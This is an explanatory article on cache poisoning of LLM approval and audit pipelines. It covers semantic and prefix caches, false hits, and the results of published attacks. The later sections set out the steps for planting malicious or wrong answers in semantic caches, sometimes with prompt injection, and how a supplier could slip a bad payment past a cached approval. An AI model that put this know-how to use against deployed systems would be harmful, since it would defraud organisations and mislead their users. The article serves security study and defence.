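# Cache poisoning of LLM-based approval and audit pipelines

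## Automated decision steps and the caches behind them

A large language model (LLM) is a program that reads text and writes text in reply. Organisations increasingly use LLMs to decide, for example, whether a payment can go out, a code change can enter a product, or a post can appear on a website. A decision step is the point in such a workflow where the model's output determines what happens next, and that output (approve, reject, or refer to a person) is a verdict. Running a model takes time and money, so many of these systems keep caches, which store earlier answers or earlier computation for reuse when a new request seems to match an old one. Cache poisoning means causing a cache to hold an item that the system will wrongly reuse for a later request. When it succeeds in an approval or audit pipeline, software acts on a verdict that the model did not produce for the current request.

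Cache poisoning predates language models. A web cache stores a copy of a page and serves it to later visitors who request the same address, so an attacker who plants a bad copy reaches those visitors too. Caches in the domain name system (DNS), which translates site names into machine addresses, are vulnerable in the same way, and one false entry can send a whole network's users to the wrong machine. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Cache Poisoning Meets LLM Systems*, trace both problems to a lack of access control and verification, and argue that the same risk has been overlooked in LLM services. However, Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Cache Me, Catch You*, point out that root causes and practical mechanisms differ substantially between kinds of cache, and an LLM service can have several kinds at once.

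### A payment request

A company might pay its suppliers through an automated workflow. A supplier fills in a form with a name, an account number and an amount, and attaches a scan of the invoice. The workflow copies these into a prompt template that the company uses for every request. The spending rules come first, then an instruction telling the model to answer either "approve" or "refer", then the details of this particular payment. If the model answers "approve", a few lines of ordinary code release the money without anyone reading the request or the answer. If it answers "refer", the request goes into an employee's queue.

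Wu, Ying and colleagues use a workflow much like this one to illustrate an attack, but they only sketch the workflow and ran their experiments on a code-review system. Products of this kind exist. Microsoft's *FAQ for AI Approvals* describes "automated decision steps in approval workflows" in Copilot Studio, the company's tool for building agents (programs in which a model chooses actions and calls other software). The customer writes the criteria in plain language, and a model returns "Approved" or "Rejected" with a rationale. One of Microsoft's examples is a rule to reject expense reports over $500 that lack a manager's prior approval. The training exercise *Expense Claims Agent with Approvals (Human-in-the-Loop)* shows the approve-or-refer variant, in which a claim reaches a person only when the automatic check calls for it.

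Prompts for this sort of work are very repetitive. *Beyond the All-in-One Agent* (2026), a benchmark that puts models into office roles, uses a single approval prompt for its finance, legal and procurement approvers, with slots for the role and the department. The answer must come from a short list of decisions, such as approve, reject or request more documents. Caching saves the most when, as here, almost all the text stays the same from one request to the next.

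It is harder to say how often a verdict leads directly to an action in practice. *Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows* (2026), a study of workflows built with the automation tool n8n, found evidence that model outputs frequently reach outside services through automated structures. It also notes that a workflow file cannot prove that the model makes independent decisions on real inputs. In one of its cases, an invoice tracker, the model only extracts the fields. Ordinary software then looks for duplicates and compares the invoice with database records, and in ambiguous cases the workflow sends a Slack message and waits for a human. The payment workflow above has none of these checks, so it is among the less protected workflows that people build.

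### Where stored work comes back in

The supplier's request may first pass through a gateway, a relay that many companies use for their model traffic. The gateway can log requests, limit them and answer some of them from a response cache, which stores complete model answers and returns them without running the model again.

The simplest response cache reuses an answer only when a new request exactly matches an earlier one. Cloudflare's *Caching* describes a gateway that joins the provider, endpoint, model name, authentication header and full request body, then runs the result through SHA-256, a cryptographic hash function that turns any input into a short fingerprint of fixed length. The gateway uses this fingerprint as the cache key, the identifier for storing and finding an answer. A lookup that finds a stored answer and reuses it is a cache hit. If even one digit of the amount changes,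 the key changes too, so the lookup fails and the model runs.

Cloudflare leaves this cache off by default, and an operator who turns it on can store an answer for 60 seconds to a month. The operator can also replace the computed key with a custom label, so that every request with that label gets the same stored answer. Cloudflare advises grouping only requests with equivalent responses. If a company put one label on all its payment requests, they would all get the same verdict until the entry expired, even without an attack.

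People rarely ask the same thing twice in the same words, so exact matching misses many repeated requests. A semantic cache is a response cache that matches requests by similar meaning. An embedding model turns each request into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text so that texts of similar meaning lie close together. The cache compares the new embedding with stored ones and reuses an answer if the similarity score reaches a set minimum, the similarity threshold. Wu, Wang and colleagues describe how GPTCache, the first and largest open-source semantic cache, works. A fast first pass picks the nearest stored requests, then a slower and more accurate model scores them. If the best score reaches the threshold (0.8 by default), the user gets that entry's answer. Otherwise the LLM generates an answer, and the cache stores it with the new request. GPTCache holds 1,000 entries by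 default. Azure, AWS and Alibaba offer simpler semantic caches that use one embedding model for both passes.

Cache entries can be database queries, generated code or an agent's actions, as well as chat replies. *From Similarity to Vulnerability* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes how, on a cache hit, an agent retrieves the stored plan and tool calls and executes them without calling the model.

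Semantic caches can produce false hits, in which the stored item is wrong for the new request. Microsoft warns that its Azure version can return responses that are "incorrect, outdated, or unsafe for the current request". It also recommends a setting that removes system messages, which contain the operator's standing instructions, before the cache compares two requests. That makes sense for a chatbot, but in the payment workflow those instructions may well include the spending rules. If so, changing the rules would not by itself stop the cache from returning verdicts that the model reached under the old ones.

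If neither response cache has an answer, the request goes to the inference server, the software that runs the model, where two more caches store computation. One stores processed images, such as the invoice scan. A vision encoder converts an image into numbers that the language model can use, and the cache keeps those numbers. On a hit, the server skips the encoder and the model uses the stored numbers. NVIDIA's *Embedding Cache* is an example, though despite its name it does not match by meaning. Wu, Ying and colleagues call this type a multimodal cache because servers treat video and audio in much the same way.

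The other is the prefix cache. A model reads a prompt as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes intermediate results for each one, called key-value states. It uses these to read later tokens and write its answer. A token's states depend only on that token and what comes before it, so two prompts that begin the same way have the same states for their shared opening. A prefix cache stores these states and reuses them when another prompt begins the same way. vLLM's *Automatic Prefix Caching* explains how vLLM, a popular open-source inference server, does this in blocks of tokens. Each block's key is a hash of the previous block's key, the block's tokens, and extras such as a hash of any image, so it represents the entire prompt up to that point.

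Caching saves enough money that few operators would want to go without it. OpenAI caches prompt prefixes by default and, on most of its recent models, charges a tenth of the ordinary input price for reused tokens. With the standard 30-minute storage, processing the same opening in ten requests then costs 2.15 times the ordinary price of processing it once, compared with ten times without the cache. The cache can hold the supplier's details as well as the fixed spending rules at the start of the prompt. OpenAI's automatic mode for its newer models saves everything up to the end of the latest eligible message, if that text is long enough, and vLLM caches every full block.

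The two response caches and the two computation caches fail differently. A response cache returns an old verdict without running the model. With a prefix cache, the model reuses old computation but, as OpenAI notes, must still process any new input and generate a new response. vLLM accordingly describes prefix caching as something that "won't change model outputs", which is true as long as each key belongs to a single opening. A collision occurs when two different inputs have the same key, or keys that the cache treats as matching. The model then writes a new verdict from the stored states of an opening that the new request does not contain. The reply does not look reused, because the model did generate it.

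The two families also overlap somewhat. Zhang, Liu and colleagues discuss research systems that store key-value states but look them up by embedding, so one prompt can reuse the computation of another that is only similar to it.

### What goes into a key

Wu, Ying and colleagues fit prefix, multimodal and semantic caches into one formula:

k = H(S(d, m), id)

Here d is the input data, such as the text of the payment request or the pixels of the scan, and m is metadata that the raw data don't include, such as an image's width, height and colour mode. S is serialisation, which writes d and m as one sequence of bytes or token numbers. The optional id identifies the user or group the request belongs to, and the separate area it marks off is called a namespace. H turns all this into the key k. H is a hash function in a prefix or image cache and the embedding model in a semantic cache. A second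 formula, v = F(R(k, K), V), describes the lookup. R searches the stored keys K for one that matches k, and F fetches the corresponding value v from the stored values V.

Exact-match response caches are not among the paper's three types, but they fit the formula. In Cloudflare's version, d is the request body, m is the provider, endpoint and model name, H is SHA-256, and the authentication header serves as id. Anything that d, m and id omit, or that S discards, cannot affect the match. For example, the lookup does not depend on whether the company has already paid this invoice or blocked this supplier yesterday, unless the request includes that information.

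From the formula the paper derives four safety rules.

**Sound serialisation.** Two inputs that S converts to the same output must mean the same thing. Text can break this rule, as images can. Some tokenisers, the programs that cut text into tokens, cannot represent characters outside their vocabulary. They replace any word containing such a character with a single "unknown" token, so different strings can yield the same sequence. If the cache's tokeniser has this flaw and the model's does not, two suppliers with different names could share a key even though the model would distinguish them.

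**Separate namespaces.** Requests from different users or groups must produce different keys, even when the requests are otherwise the same. This requirement formalises cache isolation, the practice of keeping the stored items of different users or organisations apart. Several products support it but leave it to the operator to enable. Microsoft has an optional setting that partitions the semantic cache by user or group, and vLLM accepts an optional salt, a secret value that it mixes into the first block's key. The protection depends on what counts as a user. The payment workflow calls the model with the company's single credential, whoever filled in the form, so a cache that separates by credential isolates the company from other companies but doesn't isolate its suppliers from one another.

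Cache keys must be **collision-resistant**, meaning that different byte sequences receive different keys except with negligible probability. Good cryptographic hash functions achieve this. Many inference servers used faster functions that do not, and vLLM made SHA-256 its default only in version 0.11. A semantic cache cannot meet the requirement in this form, because its embedding model is designed to give similar texts similar keys.

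**Safe retrieval.** The cache may return a value only when the match, exact or by similarity, respects the other rules. This is the loosest of the four rules. Formally, the stored key must be equivalent to the new one, but in a semantic cache, whoever sets the similarity threshold decides what counts as equivalent. *Similarity Is Not Validity* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) offers a more precise test called cache-hit validity, which requires the stored answer to fully satisfy the new request, including its facts, constraints and instructions. In the paper's example, two requests both ask for the tallest mountain in the Alps, but the stored answer, the Matterhorn, is wrong. For a payment, the test is whether "approve" is the correct verdict on that payment, and comparing requests can't establish this if the stored verdict was wrong to begin with.

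### The attacker

Wu, Ying and colleagues distinguish two goals an attacker may have. The first is to deceive users, so that somebody who asks a chatbot an innocent question receives a planted answer, perhaps with a link to a fraudulent site. The second is to corrupt the system's own decisions, for instance by hiding malicious content from a model that moderates posts or audits code. Poisoning an approval pipeline has the second goal. Research on the first is still relevant, because a semantic cache returns a planted answer to a program in the same way as to a person.

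The attacker in this literature is an ordinary customer who does not break into the storage. Wu, Wang and colleagues assume a standard end user who sends requests and sees the replies, using several accounts if necessary. Wu, Ying and colleagues assume the attacker can also observe response times and error codes. In the attack that Zhang, Liu and colleagues study, the attacker influences which stored value the cache will reuse but never overwrites one.

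In the payment workflow, this attacker is a supplier with access to the form. The attack is in one respect easier than attacking a chatbot, where deceiving other users requires guessing roughly what they will ask. The supplier can write and send both requests, first a harmless one whose verdict or computation is cached, and then the bad payment request that should have failed. Even a cache that kept suppliers separate would treat both requests as coming from the same user.

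In other respects, the papers assume conditions that favor the attacker. In the payment attack that Wu, Ying and colleagues sketch, the attacker must know the full opening of the company's prompt and submit text through the same model interface as the workflow. A supplier using a web form may be able to do neither, since the workflow wraps everything the supplier types in the company's own text. Wu, Ying and colleagues also assume unlimited requests and readable outputs, and they concede that rate limits and authenticated access would reduce the opportunity for attack in practice. An employee who can call the company's shared model service directly fits these assumptions better.

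Several other attacks resemble cache poisoning. In prompt injection, the request or an attached document contains instructions that the model obeys, whereas a request that hits a poisoned cache need not contain any malicious text. The two can occur together, since an attacker may well use an injected instruction to obtain the answer that goes into the cache. In a poisoned document store, the attacker alters texts that the model looks up before answering. As Zhang, Yao and colleagues observe, the model still processes those texts, while a semantic cache returns its stored answer directly. Poisoning an agent's memory works similarly, but the attacker alters the notes that the agent keeps between tasks, which the model also reads before it acts. Timing leaks compromise privacy, because an unusually fast reply reveals that somebody has already sent the same or similar text. *LaCache* (2026),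 a paper on making semantic caches robust, divides attacks on LLM caches into privacy attacks, mainly timing leaks, and integrity attacks, which include poisoning. Timing can also be useful in integrity attacks. The attacker in Zhang, Liu and colleagues' study uses response times, among other signals, to work out whether a request has hit the cache.

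## Why similar requests can need different decisions

A semantic cache can cause a wrong payment even without an attacker. Suppose a company's rule is to refer every payment over $500 to an employee. In March a printing firm bills $480, the model answers "approve", and the cache stores that verdict. In April the same firm sends a genuine bill for $4,800. The form and prompt template are the same, so the new prompt differs from the old one only by a date and a zero. The correct verdict is now "refer", but if the similarity score reaches the threshold, the workflow reuses the stored "approve" and pays. The same error could occur when a request has a familiar payee's name but a new account number.

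### How little an embedding moves

An exact-match cache would keep the two invoices separate, since changing a single digit produces an unrelated key. Zhang, Liu and colleagues point out that a semantic cache saves money only if small changes in wording produce small changes in the key. The embedding does not show which of those changes matter to an accounts department.

The usual similarity score is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. Zhang, Yao and colleagues give scores for a few pairs of questions. Two wordings of a question about when Samuel Blackwell died score 0.996. Adding the year 1945 to one of them, as part of a poisoning test, changes the model's answer to 1945 but lowers the score only to 0.974, still far above the threshold of 0.90. In another pair, adding "Please tell me" leaves the answer unchanged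 but lowers the score from 0.986 to 0.939, about twice as large a drop. These are single examples, not averages.

*Synchronous Verified Semantic Caching* (Xin and Abouelseoud, 2026) gives more pairs of this kind. Questions about pausing and about cancelling a subscription score as highly similar but need different answers. The names of presidents George H.W. Bush and George W. Bush differ by one initial. "Convert audio to video" and "convert video to audio" contain the same words.

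Practitioners who discussed the subscription example proposed a simple fix, forbidding reuse whenever the main verbs differ. Xin and Abouelseoud tried this on matches with similarity between 0.80 and 0.97, and it didn't help. They used a second model to check whether a stored answer fits the new question, and measured how often it ranked a reusable match above a non-reusable one (guessing would score 50%). On one dataset this figure fell from 86% to 77% among the matches that shared a verb, and on two others it did not rise. The filter had removed the easy cases and left pairs like the audio and video one. In the payment workflow the filter would remove nothing, since every request asks for the same action.

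All these examples are short questions. In a payment prompt, the amount is a few characters in perhaps a page of text that never changes. The embedding compresses the whole page into one list of numbers, so a different amount probably changes the similarity score even less. An operator could give the amount more weight by embedding only the details from the form, but the cache key would then omit the spending rules.

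### What a threshold cannot separate

Cache-hit validity, the requirement that a stored answer fully satisfy the new request, makes it possible to state the problem exactly. For a stored request k, Zhang, Yao and colleagues define two sets of incoming requests q:

V(k) = {q : the answer stored for k is valid for q}

A(k) = {q : cos(E(k), E(q)) ≥ τ}

E is the embedding model and τ is the similarity threshold. V(k) is the set of requests for which reusing the cached answer would be right, and A(k) is the set for which the cache does reuse it. In an ideal cache, the two sets are identical. A false hit is a request in A(k) but not in V(k).

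A threshold can correctly decide which requests reuse a cached verdict only if every request that should reuse it scores higher than every request that should not. Suppose the printing firm sends another $480 invoice with a chatty covering note, and it scores 0.94 against the March request, while the $4,800 request scores 0.97. Any threshold low enough for the new $480 invoice to reuse the March verdict also allows the $4,800 request to reuse it.

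Reusing an answer can also be valid in only one direction. In an audit, a finding that a whole contract complies with policy may well settle a later question about one clause, but a finding about that clause does not settle whether the whole contract complies. A symmetrical score like cosine similarity cannot express this difference. *Which Eviction Policy Should an LLM Cache Use?* (2026) uses a one-way test, in which a judge model decides whether a correct and complete answer to the old question would also be a correct and complete answer to the new one.

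One might hope that a cleverer comparison of the embeddings would do better than a cosine. Zhang, Yao and colleagues argue that any such method has a ceiling. Let X be the two request texts and the stored answer, Z the pair of request embeddings, and Y whether the hit is valid. Software computes Z from X, so by a standard result in information theory, the data processing inequality,

I(Y; Z) ≤ I(Y; X)

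where I measures how much knowing one thing reveals about the other. If the embedding model has lost the difference between $480 and $4,800, no later calculation on the embeddings can bring it back.

To test this, they also trained classifiers to recognise invalid hits, set to reject about 5% of good ones. A classifier that used the two request embeddings blocked 61.5% of poisoned hits of a kind absent from its training. Adding the embedding of the stored answer raised this to 76.3%. The model had generated each answer from the stored request with no randomness, so the improvement probably came from information in the request text that its embedding had lost. An approval workflow could expect less benefit from adding the answer's embedding, because "approve" has the same embedding whatever the amount was.

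### A lower bound on false hits

Zhang, Liu and colleagues prove a lower bound on the share of hits that are false. Take one stored verdict and a stream of incoming requests. Write P(hit) for the probability that a request matches the stored one, and P(valid) for the probability that the stored verdict would be right for a request, whether or not it matches. Then

P(false | hit) ≥ 1 − P(valid) / P(hit)

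The proof takes two lines:

1. Valid hits are some of the requests for which reuse would be valid, so P(valid and hit) ≤ P(valid).
2. Dividing by P(hit) gives P(valid | hit) ≤ P(valid) / P(hit), and P(false | hit) = 1 − P(valid | hit).

Suppose 10% of requests could validly reuse the stored verdict, but the cache returns it for 40%. Out of 1,000 requests, 400 are hits and at most 100 of those can be valid, so at least 300 hits (75%) are false.

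Zhang, Liu and colleagues use the bound to formalise a trade-off between hit rate and security, but I think the mathematics supports a narrower claim.

The bound follows from counting, so it holds for any matching rule, exact or fuzzy, and doesn't depend on embeddings. If a cache hits more often than reuse is valid, at least the excess hits must be wrong. When P(valid) is at least as large as P(hit), the bound is zero or negative and doesn't rule out any error rate.

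A cache's overall error rate is often uninformative in approval workflows, because there are only a few possible verdicts and most requests probably deserve the same one. Suppose 950 of 1,000 payment requests deserve "approve" and 50 deserve "refer", and every request matches one stored approval. Only 5% of the hits are false, but they are all 50 of the payments that the check exists to stop. An operator who wants to know whether a cache is safe should therefore measure its errors on the requests that ought to fail.

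### Error rates on ordinary traffic

In *vCache*, Schroeder, Desai and colleagues (2025) built four benchmarks for semantic caches because they found no realistic open ones. The first has 60,000 prompts based on LM Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. The second has 150,000 web searches, the third has 45,000 classification prompts with answers of a few words, and the fourth has a mixture of 27,500 prompts chosen to include many that no stored answer fits. On the classification set, the similarity scores of right and wrong matches overlapped heavily, and the best threshold varied widely from one stored prompt to another.

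Two later papers report results for fixed thresholds on these benchmarks. Xin and Abouelseoud count wrong answers as a share of all requests, so the table shows their figures divided by the hit rate to make them comparable.

| Share of hits that were wrong | Zhang, Yao and colleagues, threshold 0.90 | Xin and Abouelseoud, 0.80 | Same, 0.97 | Same, 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LM Arena | 84.2% | 11.4% | 7.1% | 7.4% |
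| Web search | 85.8% | 40.1% | 16.6% | 12.6% |
| Classification | 46.7% | – | – | – |

The gap between 84.2% and 11.4% on the same benchmark is surprising, especially because the higher figure comes with the stricter threshold. Neither paper explains it. The embedding models differ, and a score of 0.90 may not indicate the same degree of similarity in both. Zhang, Yao and colleagues used a small model with non-default settings, while Xin and Abouelseoud used the embeddings supplied with the benchmarks, which came from larger models. Xin and Abouelseoud also stored every request, including those that hit the cache, which gives later requests closer neighbours to match. Whatever the cause, an error rate measured on one deployment does not reliably predict the rate on another, even at the same threshold.

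The labels are imperfect too. Both papers count a hit as right if the benchmark puts the two prompts in the same group, rather than checking the answer. Xin and Abouelseoud had one person check a sample without seeing the labels, and estimate that above a similarity of 0.97, about 82% of the LM Arena hits labelled wrong were in fact reusable, often because the questions differed only in word order. That would cut the 7.1% in the table to a little over 1%. Between 0.80 and 0.97, the LM Arena labels were much more reliable. The checker disagreed with only 3 of 25 "wrong" labels there, compared with 10 of 25 for web searches.

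Benchmarks of paraphrases may also contain more repetition than a real workflow. Xin and Abouelseoud therefore examined customer-support messages on Twitter and treated two questions as equivalent if the company had sent nearly the same reply. By this test, only 1.0% to 1.5% of matches between 0.80 and 0.97 were reusable for Amazon's support account. For Comcast's, the share was 1.0% in the earlier messages and 5.2% in the later ones. The test probably understates valid reuse, because support staff can word the same answer differently. Still, the results suggest that similar messages may often need different replies in business traffic, where many people write about similar problems with different accounts.

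Schroeder and colleagues' own system, vCache, replaces the single threshold with one for each stored prompt. Whenever the model answers a request afresh, vCache records how similar the request was to its nearest stored prompt and whether the old answer agreed with the new one. From these records it estimates p, the probability that reuse at a given similarity would be right. The operator sets a maximum error rate δ, and vCache runs the model with a probability of at least

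((1 − δ) − p) / (1 − p)

If δ is 1% and p is 90%, this comes to 0.9, so the model handles nine such requests in ten. The system estimates p cautiously because it may have seen few examples. Schroeder and colleagues report up to 12.5 times more cache hits and up to 26 times fewer errors than with fixed thresholds.

Others have found that this safety removes most of the savings from caching. With δ at 1%, Xin and Abouelseoud's version answered 1.2% of LM Arena requests from the cache, partly because each entry needs at least four real observations before vCache reuses it. *Semantic Caches for LLM Web Services Leave Their Error Budget Unspent* (2026) reports a higher but still modest 6.6% to 6.7%.

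The guarantee is also weaker than an approval workflow needs. It covers the average over all requests, so a 1% limit permits ten wrong verdicts in the 1,000 payments above, and all ten could be among the 50 that should have gone to a person. It assumes that requests are independent draws from an unchanging distribution. Comcast's traffic did not fit that assumption, and an attacker's requests would not either. The guarantee also limits how often the cache disagrees with the model, which may itself be wrong. *Many Steps into One* (2026) tested memory reuse by agents and found that between 62% and 92% of the hits in a vCache-style cache were wrong when checked against the true answers, in line with the model's own poor accuracy on those tasks.

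### Keys that omit part of the decision

This problem also affects exact-match caches, because better matching cannot recover information that the cache key omits. In *Beyond Query Similarity*, Pan, Tian and colleagues (2026) list conditions that can change while the request's wording stays the same, including whom the response protects, what the user is authorized to do, what evidence supports the answer and the state of the connected tools.

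Zhang, Yao and colleagues note that some systems build the cache key from only the last message of a conversation. If an employee discusses an invoice with an approval assistant and finishes with "So can this one go out?", the key contains no payee or amount. The next employee who ends with those words gets the first employee's verdict, because the two keys have a similarity of exactly 1. An attacker could also put harmful content in an earlier message, where a defence that inspects only the key would miss it. Including the earlier messages in the key helps, but similarity is still a weak guide to whether reuse is acceptable. Xin and Abouelseoud cite work by Atalar and colleagues on five sets of multi-turn conversations, in which embedding distance ranked an acceptable reuse above an unacceptable one only 62% to 74% of the time.

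**The policy in force.** If the spending limit falls from $500 to $300, a stored approval for $480 is out of date. Many operators keep their rules in the system prompt, so a cache can handle this by storing a hash of that prompt with each entry. Spring AI, a library that connects Java programs to language models, does this in its semantic cache. Spring's advisory *Semantic Cache Cross-Tenant Isolation Bypass via SHA-256 Truncation* (2026) warns that in version 2.0.0, unrelated contexts could share cached responses despite the hash. Spring rated the flaw, CVE-2026-59308, medium severity and fixed it in version 2.0.1.

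As the title indicates, the problem came from shortening the hash. SHA-256 produces 256 bits, and each bit that software discards halves the number of possible values. If a program kept only 32 bits, there would be an even chance that at least two of about 77,000 different system prompts shared a value. Few companies have that many prompts, so accidental matches would be rare with 32 bits, but somebody who can write system prompts could search for a match deliberately. If the prompts for two departments with different spending limits matched, the departments would share cached verdicts, and a request under the strict rules could receive an approval granted under the lenient ones.

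**The user.** The same request may be acceptable from a finance director but not from a trainee. Another Spring AI flaw shows how a missing identifier can mix up users. It affected chat memory, which stores earlier messages for the model to read. Chat memory is not a response cache, but it must also retrieve the right person's data. Aikido (2026), a security company, explains that affected versions used a default conversation identifier when the application did not set one, which could mix different users' conversations. Tenable's *CVE-2026-41712* (2026) lists the flaw as high severity. A developer who tested the application alone would probably have missed it, because the default works correctly with one user.

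A verdict may depend on retrieved evidence, such as a purchase order, a list of blocked suppliers or a budget balance. Pan and colleagues cite research by Shah that identifies changes in retrieved evidence and in source versions as a cause of invalid cached answers. Whether the cache key reflects such a change depends on when the evidence is fetched. If the workflow fetches the purchase order first and pastes it into the prompt, a new version changes the key in a cache that hashes the full prompt. If the model requests the purchase order itself, the cache has already computed the key and looked for a match. On a hit, the model doesn't run, so the order is never fetched.

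Operators have a reason to leave fields out of the cache key, since each added field divides the cache into smaller parts. Zhang, Liu and colleagues make this point about per-user caches, which lower the hit rate, increase model calls and store near-duplicate entries. A payment key that included the supplier, invoice number, amount, policy version and current budget would match almost nothing except a resubmission of the same invoice, and a company would usually want to stop that payment anyway.

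## Planting responses in similarity-matched caches

False hits can happen by accident, but an attacker can also cause them deliberately. The attacker sends a request whose answer the cache will store, and the cache later returns that answer for a different request. Several research groups tested such attacks in 2026, and most of their reported success rates were between about 60% and 95%. The rates depend heavily on how each group set up its cache, and almost all the tests used questions and answers instead of approval forms.

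### The stages of an attack

Wu, Wang and colleagues give an example in their conference slides. A user asks where the security conference NDSS 2026 will be held. The cache's first pass picks the nearest stored questions (five in the group's tests of GPTCache), and its second pass scores them. If none reaches the threshold, the LLM answers "San Diego", and the cache stores the question and answer. The next person to ask where the conference is "taking place" gets the stored answer. If an attacker has already planted an entry with the answer "Wakanda", a fictional country, that person gets "Wakanda" instead.

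To plant a response, the attacker first needs a request that makes the model produce it. Wu, Wang and colleagues point out that the attacker writes the whole request, so ordinary wording is often enough. They compared asking for the content directly, supplying false background text that makes the wrong answer look right, and using prompt injection to tell the model to disregard the question.

The cache must then store the answer, which normally happens only if the attacker's request misses the cache. In one failed attempt, the attacker wanted people who asked about the Earth's inner core to be told "molten rock". The cache already held a question about the name for molten rock beneath the surface, and the attacker's request was similar enough to hit it. The model never ran, so the cache stored nothing new. For users who need accuracy, GPTCache has an option that skips the lookup but still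 stores the answer. If a service lets outside callers use this option, an attacker can store an answer even when the request resembles a cached question.

Finally, a later request has to match the planted entry closely enough to reach the threshold, and more closely than it matches any other stored question, because the cache returns only the best match. The attacker can check this by sending the target question and reading the reply.

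Zhang, Yao and colleagues describe a planted request as a rewording of the target question plus some extra content. They assume that the model answers every honest rewording correctly, so the extra content must cause the wrong answer. But the victim's question doesn't contain that content, so adding it normally makes the planted request less similar to the question and less likely to match. When they scattered the extra content through the text to make it harder to detect, the attack never succeeded, even against a cache with no defence.

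*LaCache* measures the two difficulties separately:

P(success) = P(wanted answer) × P(match | wanted answer)

Its experiments repeated two published attacks, with 500 attempts each. An attack from Wu, Wang and colleagues, with some added tuning, produced the answer the attacker wanted 73% of the time and then matched the victim's question 95% of the time, so it succeeded about 69% of the time overall. The attack by Zhang, Liu and colleagues produced the answer 95% of the time but matched only 80% of the time, or 76% overall. The difference in match rates makes sense because the first attack keeps the victim's question in the planted request, while the second starts from unrelated text and has to move its embedding towards the question.

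### Semantic keys as fuzzy hashes

Zhang, Liu and colleagues argue that the weakness is inherent in semantic caching. They treat a semantic key as a fuzzy hash, a function that gives similar inputs the same or similar outputs. A good cryptographic hash function gives similar inputs very different outputs, a property called the avalanche effect. In its strict version, flipping one input bit flips each output bit with 50% probability.

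A cache can reduce each embedding to a string of bits, as some research systems do for key-value states. Each bit of the key records which side of a random plane the embedding lies on. If the angle between two embeddings is θ radians, they differ on a given bit with probability θ/π, which is about 8% for a cosine similarity of 0.97.

The argument has three steps:

1. A semantic cache saves money by matching paraphrases, so nearby inputs must have keys that the cache treats as the same.
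2. Collision resistance requires that nobody can feasibly find two different inputs with matching keys.
3. Anyone can write a paraphrase, so a semantic key cannot be collision-resistant.

This argument is sound, and a better embedding model would not change it. However, collisions between different wordings of the same question are harmless and are the reason for having the cache. An operator needs only the weaker guarantee that nobody can feasibly find two requests that match but need different answers, and the argument does not show that such a guarantee is impossible. If an ideal embedding model placed two requests close together only when the same answer suited both, its keys would collide constantly but the cache would still be safe.

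Real caches are unsafe because real embedding models fall short of this ideal, as the subscription and invoice examples show, and because attackers can find the bad pairs with reasonable effort. The fuzzy-hash argument makes the second point plausible, since an attacker can approach a match gradually by making small changes to the text, but only experiments can establish it.

*LaCache* gives a more exact definition of this kind of key. For two embeddings z and z′ at distance d,

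P(h(z) = h(z′)) > p₁ if d(z, z′) < δ₁

P(h(z) = h(z′)) < p₂ if d(z, z′) > δ₂

where h produces the key, p₁ is larger than p₂, and δ₁ is smaller than δ₂. Close embeddings usually share a key, and distant ones rarely do. So a semantic key does resist some collisions. In a check on 500 pairs of paraphrases and 500 pairs of unrelated questions, there was a clear gap between the two sets of distances. But d is the distance between embeddings, and an attacker looks for texts whose embeddings are close although their meanings are not.

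The comparison with a hash is also looser for caches that use a similarity threshold. Request A can match B, and B can match C, without A matching C, so matching requests don't all share a single key. This limits the attacker somewhat, because one planted entry affects only the requests near it, and covering the many ways people might ask something can take several entries.

### Results on GPTCache and three cloud services

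Wu, Wang and colleagues took questions from three public datasets: TriviaQA (trivia), SQuAD (questions about Wikipedia passages) and MS-MARCO (real Bing searches). In each trial they picked a target question at random, filled the cache with 1,000 other questions and tried to plant a wrong answer, usually a few words long. Then they sent the target question. They ran 500 trials for each combination of method and platform, and an LLM judged whether the reply meant the same as the planted answer. A manual check of 150 judgements found two disagreements.

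In the black-box setting, the attacker doesn't know the embedding model or the threshold, and includes the target question in the planted request. In the white-box setting, the attacker knows both and can tune the wording on a private copy. The similarity between a planted request and its target averaged 0.87 for black-box attacks and 0.94 for white-box attacks. All the cloud tests were black-box, and the researchers ran them on their own deployments to avoid affecting other customers.

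| How the attacker obtained the answer | AWS | Azure | Alibaba | GPTCache, black-box | GPTCache, white-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 79% | 85% | 92% | 84% | 86% |
| False background text | 76% | 90% | 77% | 78% | 87% |
| Instruction to disregard the question | 87% | 91% | 93% | 94% | 98% |

The paper summarises these results as 88% for GPTCache, 82% for AWS, 89% for Azure and 87% for Alibaba, although the three AWS results average 81%. The GPTCache figure averages the black-box results (85%) and the white-box results (90%), so the attacker gained only about five percentage points from knowing the embedding model.

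That difference is small partly because the victim in the test asks exactly the question the attacker prepared for. Wu, Wang and colleagues also had a model reword each of 20 target questions in 20 ways. On average, 95.7% of the rewordings received the planted answer in the black-box setting, but only 70.0% in the white-box setting. These figures probably cover only targets that the attack had already poisoned, since 95.7% is higher than the black-box attack's overall success rate. The researchers attribute the lower white-box figure to tuning, which fits the planted request to one exact wording. The simpler black-box attack may therefore work better against real users, who phrase questions in their own way.

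Alibaba confirmed the risk and said it would add a warning to its documentation. AWS and Azure replied that they were still investigating.

### Attacks that start from unrelated text

Zhang, Liu and colleagues attempted a harder attack, in which the planted requests didn't include the victim's question. Each request began with one of 4,185 malicious instructions, and a search program added text until the request's embedding was close to the question's. The victims' questions were 50 benign questions from Natural Questions, a dataset of Google searches, and the similarity threshold was 0.8.

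The attack has two variants. In the first, the attacker tests each candidate on the target system, which is slow because old entries must expire between tries. In the second, the attacker tests candidates on a local substitute that uses a public embedding model, then sends only the promising ones to the target.

| | First variant | Second variant |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate, GPTCache | 86.9% | 83.1% |
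| Malicious behaviour in the reply, GPTCache | 81.1% | 77.1% |
| Hit rate, AWS | 80.6% | 78.2% |
| Hit rate, Azure | 88.3% | 86.7% |

The second row is lower than the first because the model refuses some of the malicious instructions. A simpler search method reached a hit rate of 36.2% on GPTCache and 12% to 15% on the cloud services, so the quality of the search matters a great deal. The choice of LLM had little effect on the second variant's hit rate, which stayed between 81.0% and 84.6% across five LLMs, as one would expect when the match takes place before the LLM runs. The paper also applies the attack to agents' tool calls and to a trading agent.

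The percentages are not multiples of 2%, so they must average several trials per question. But with only fifty questions, the gap of about four points between the variants on GPTCache could still be chance.

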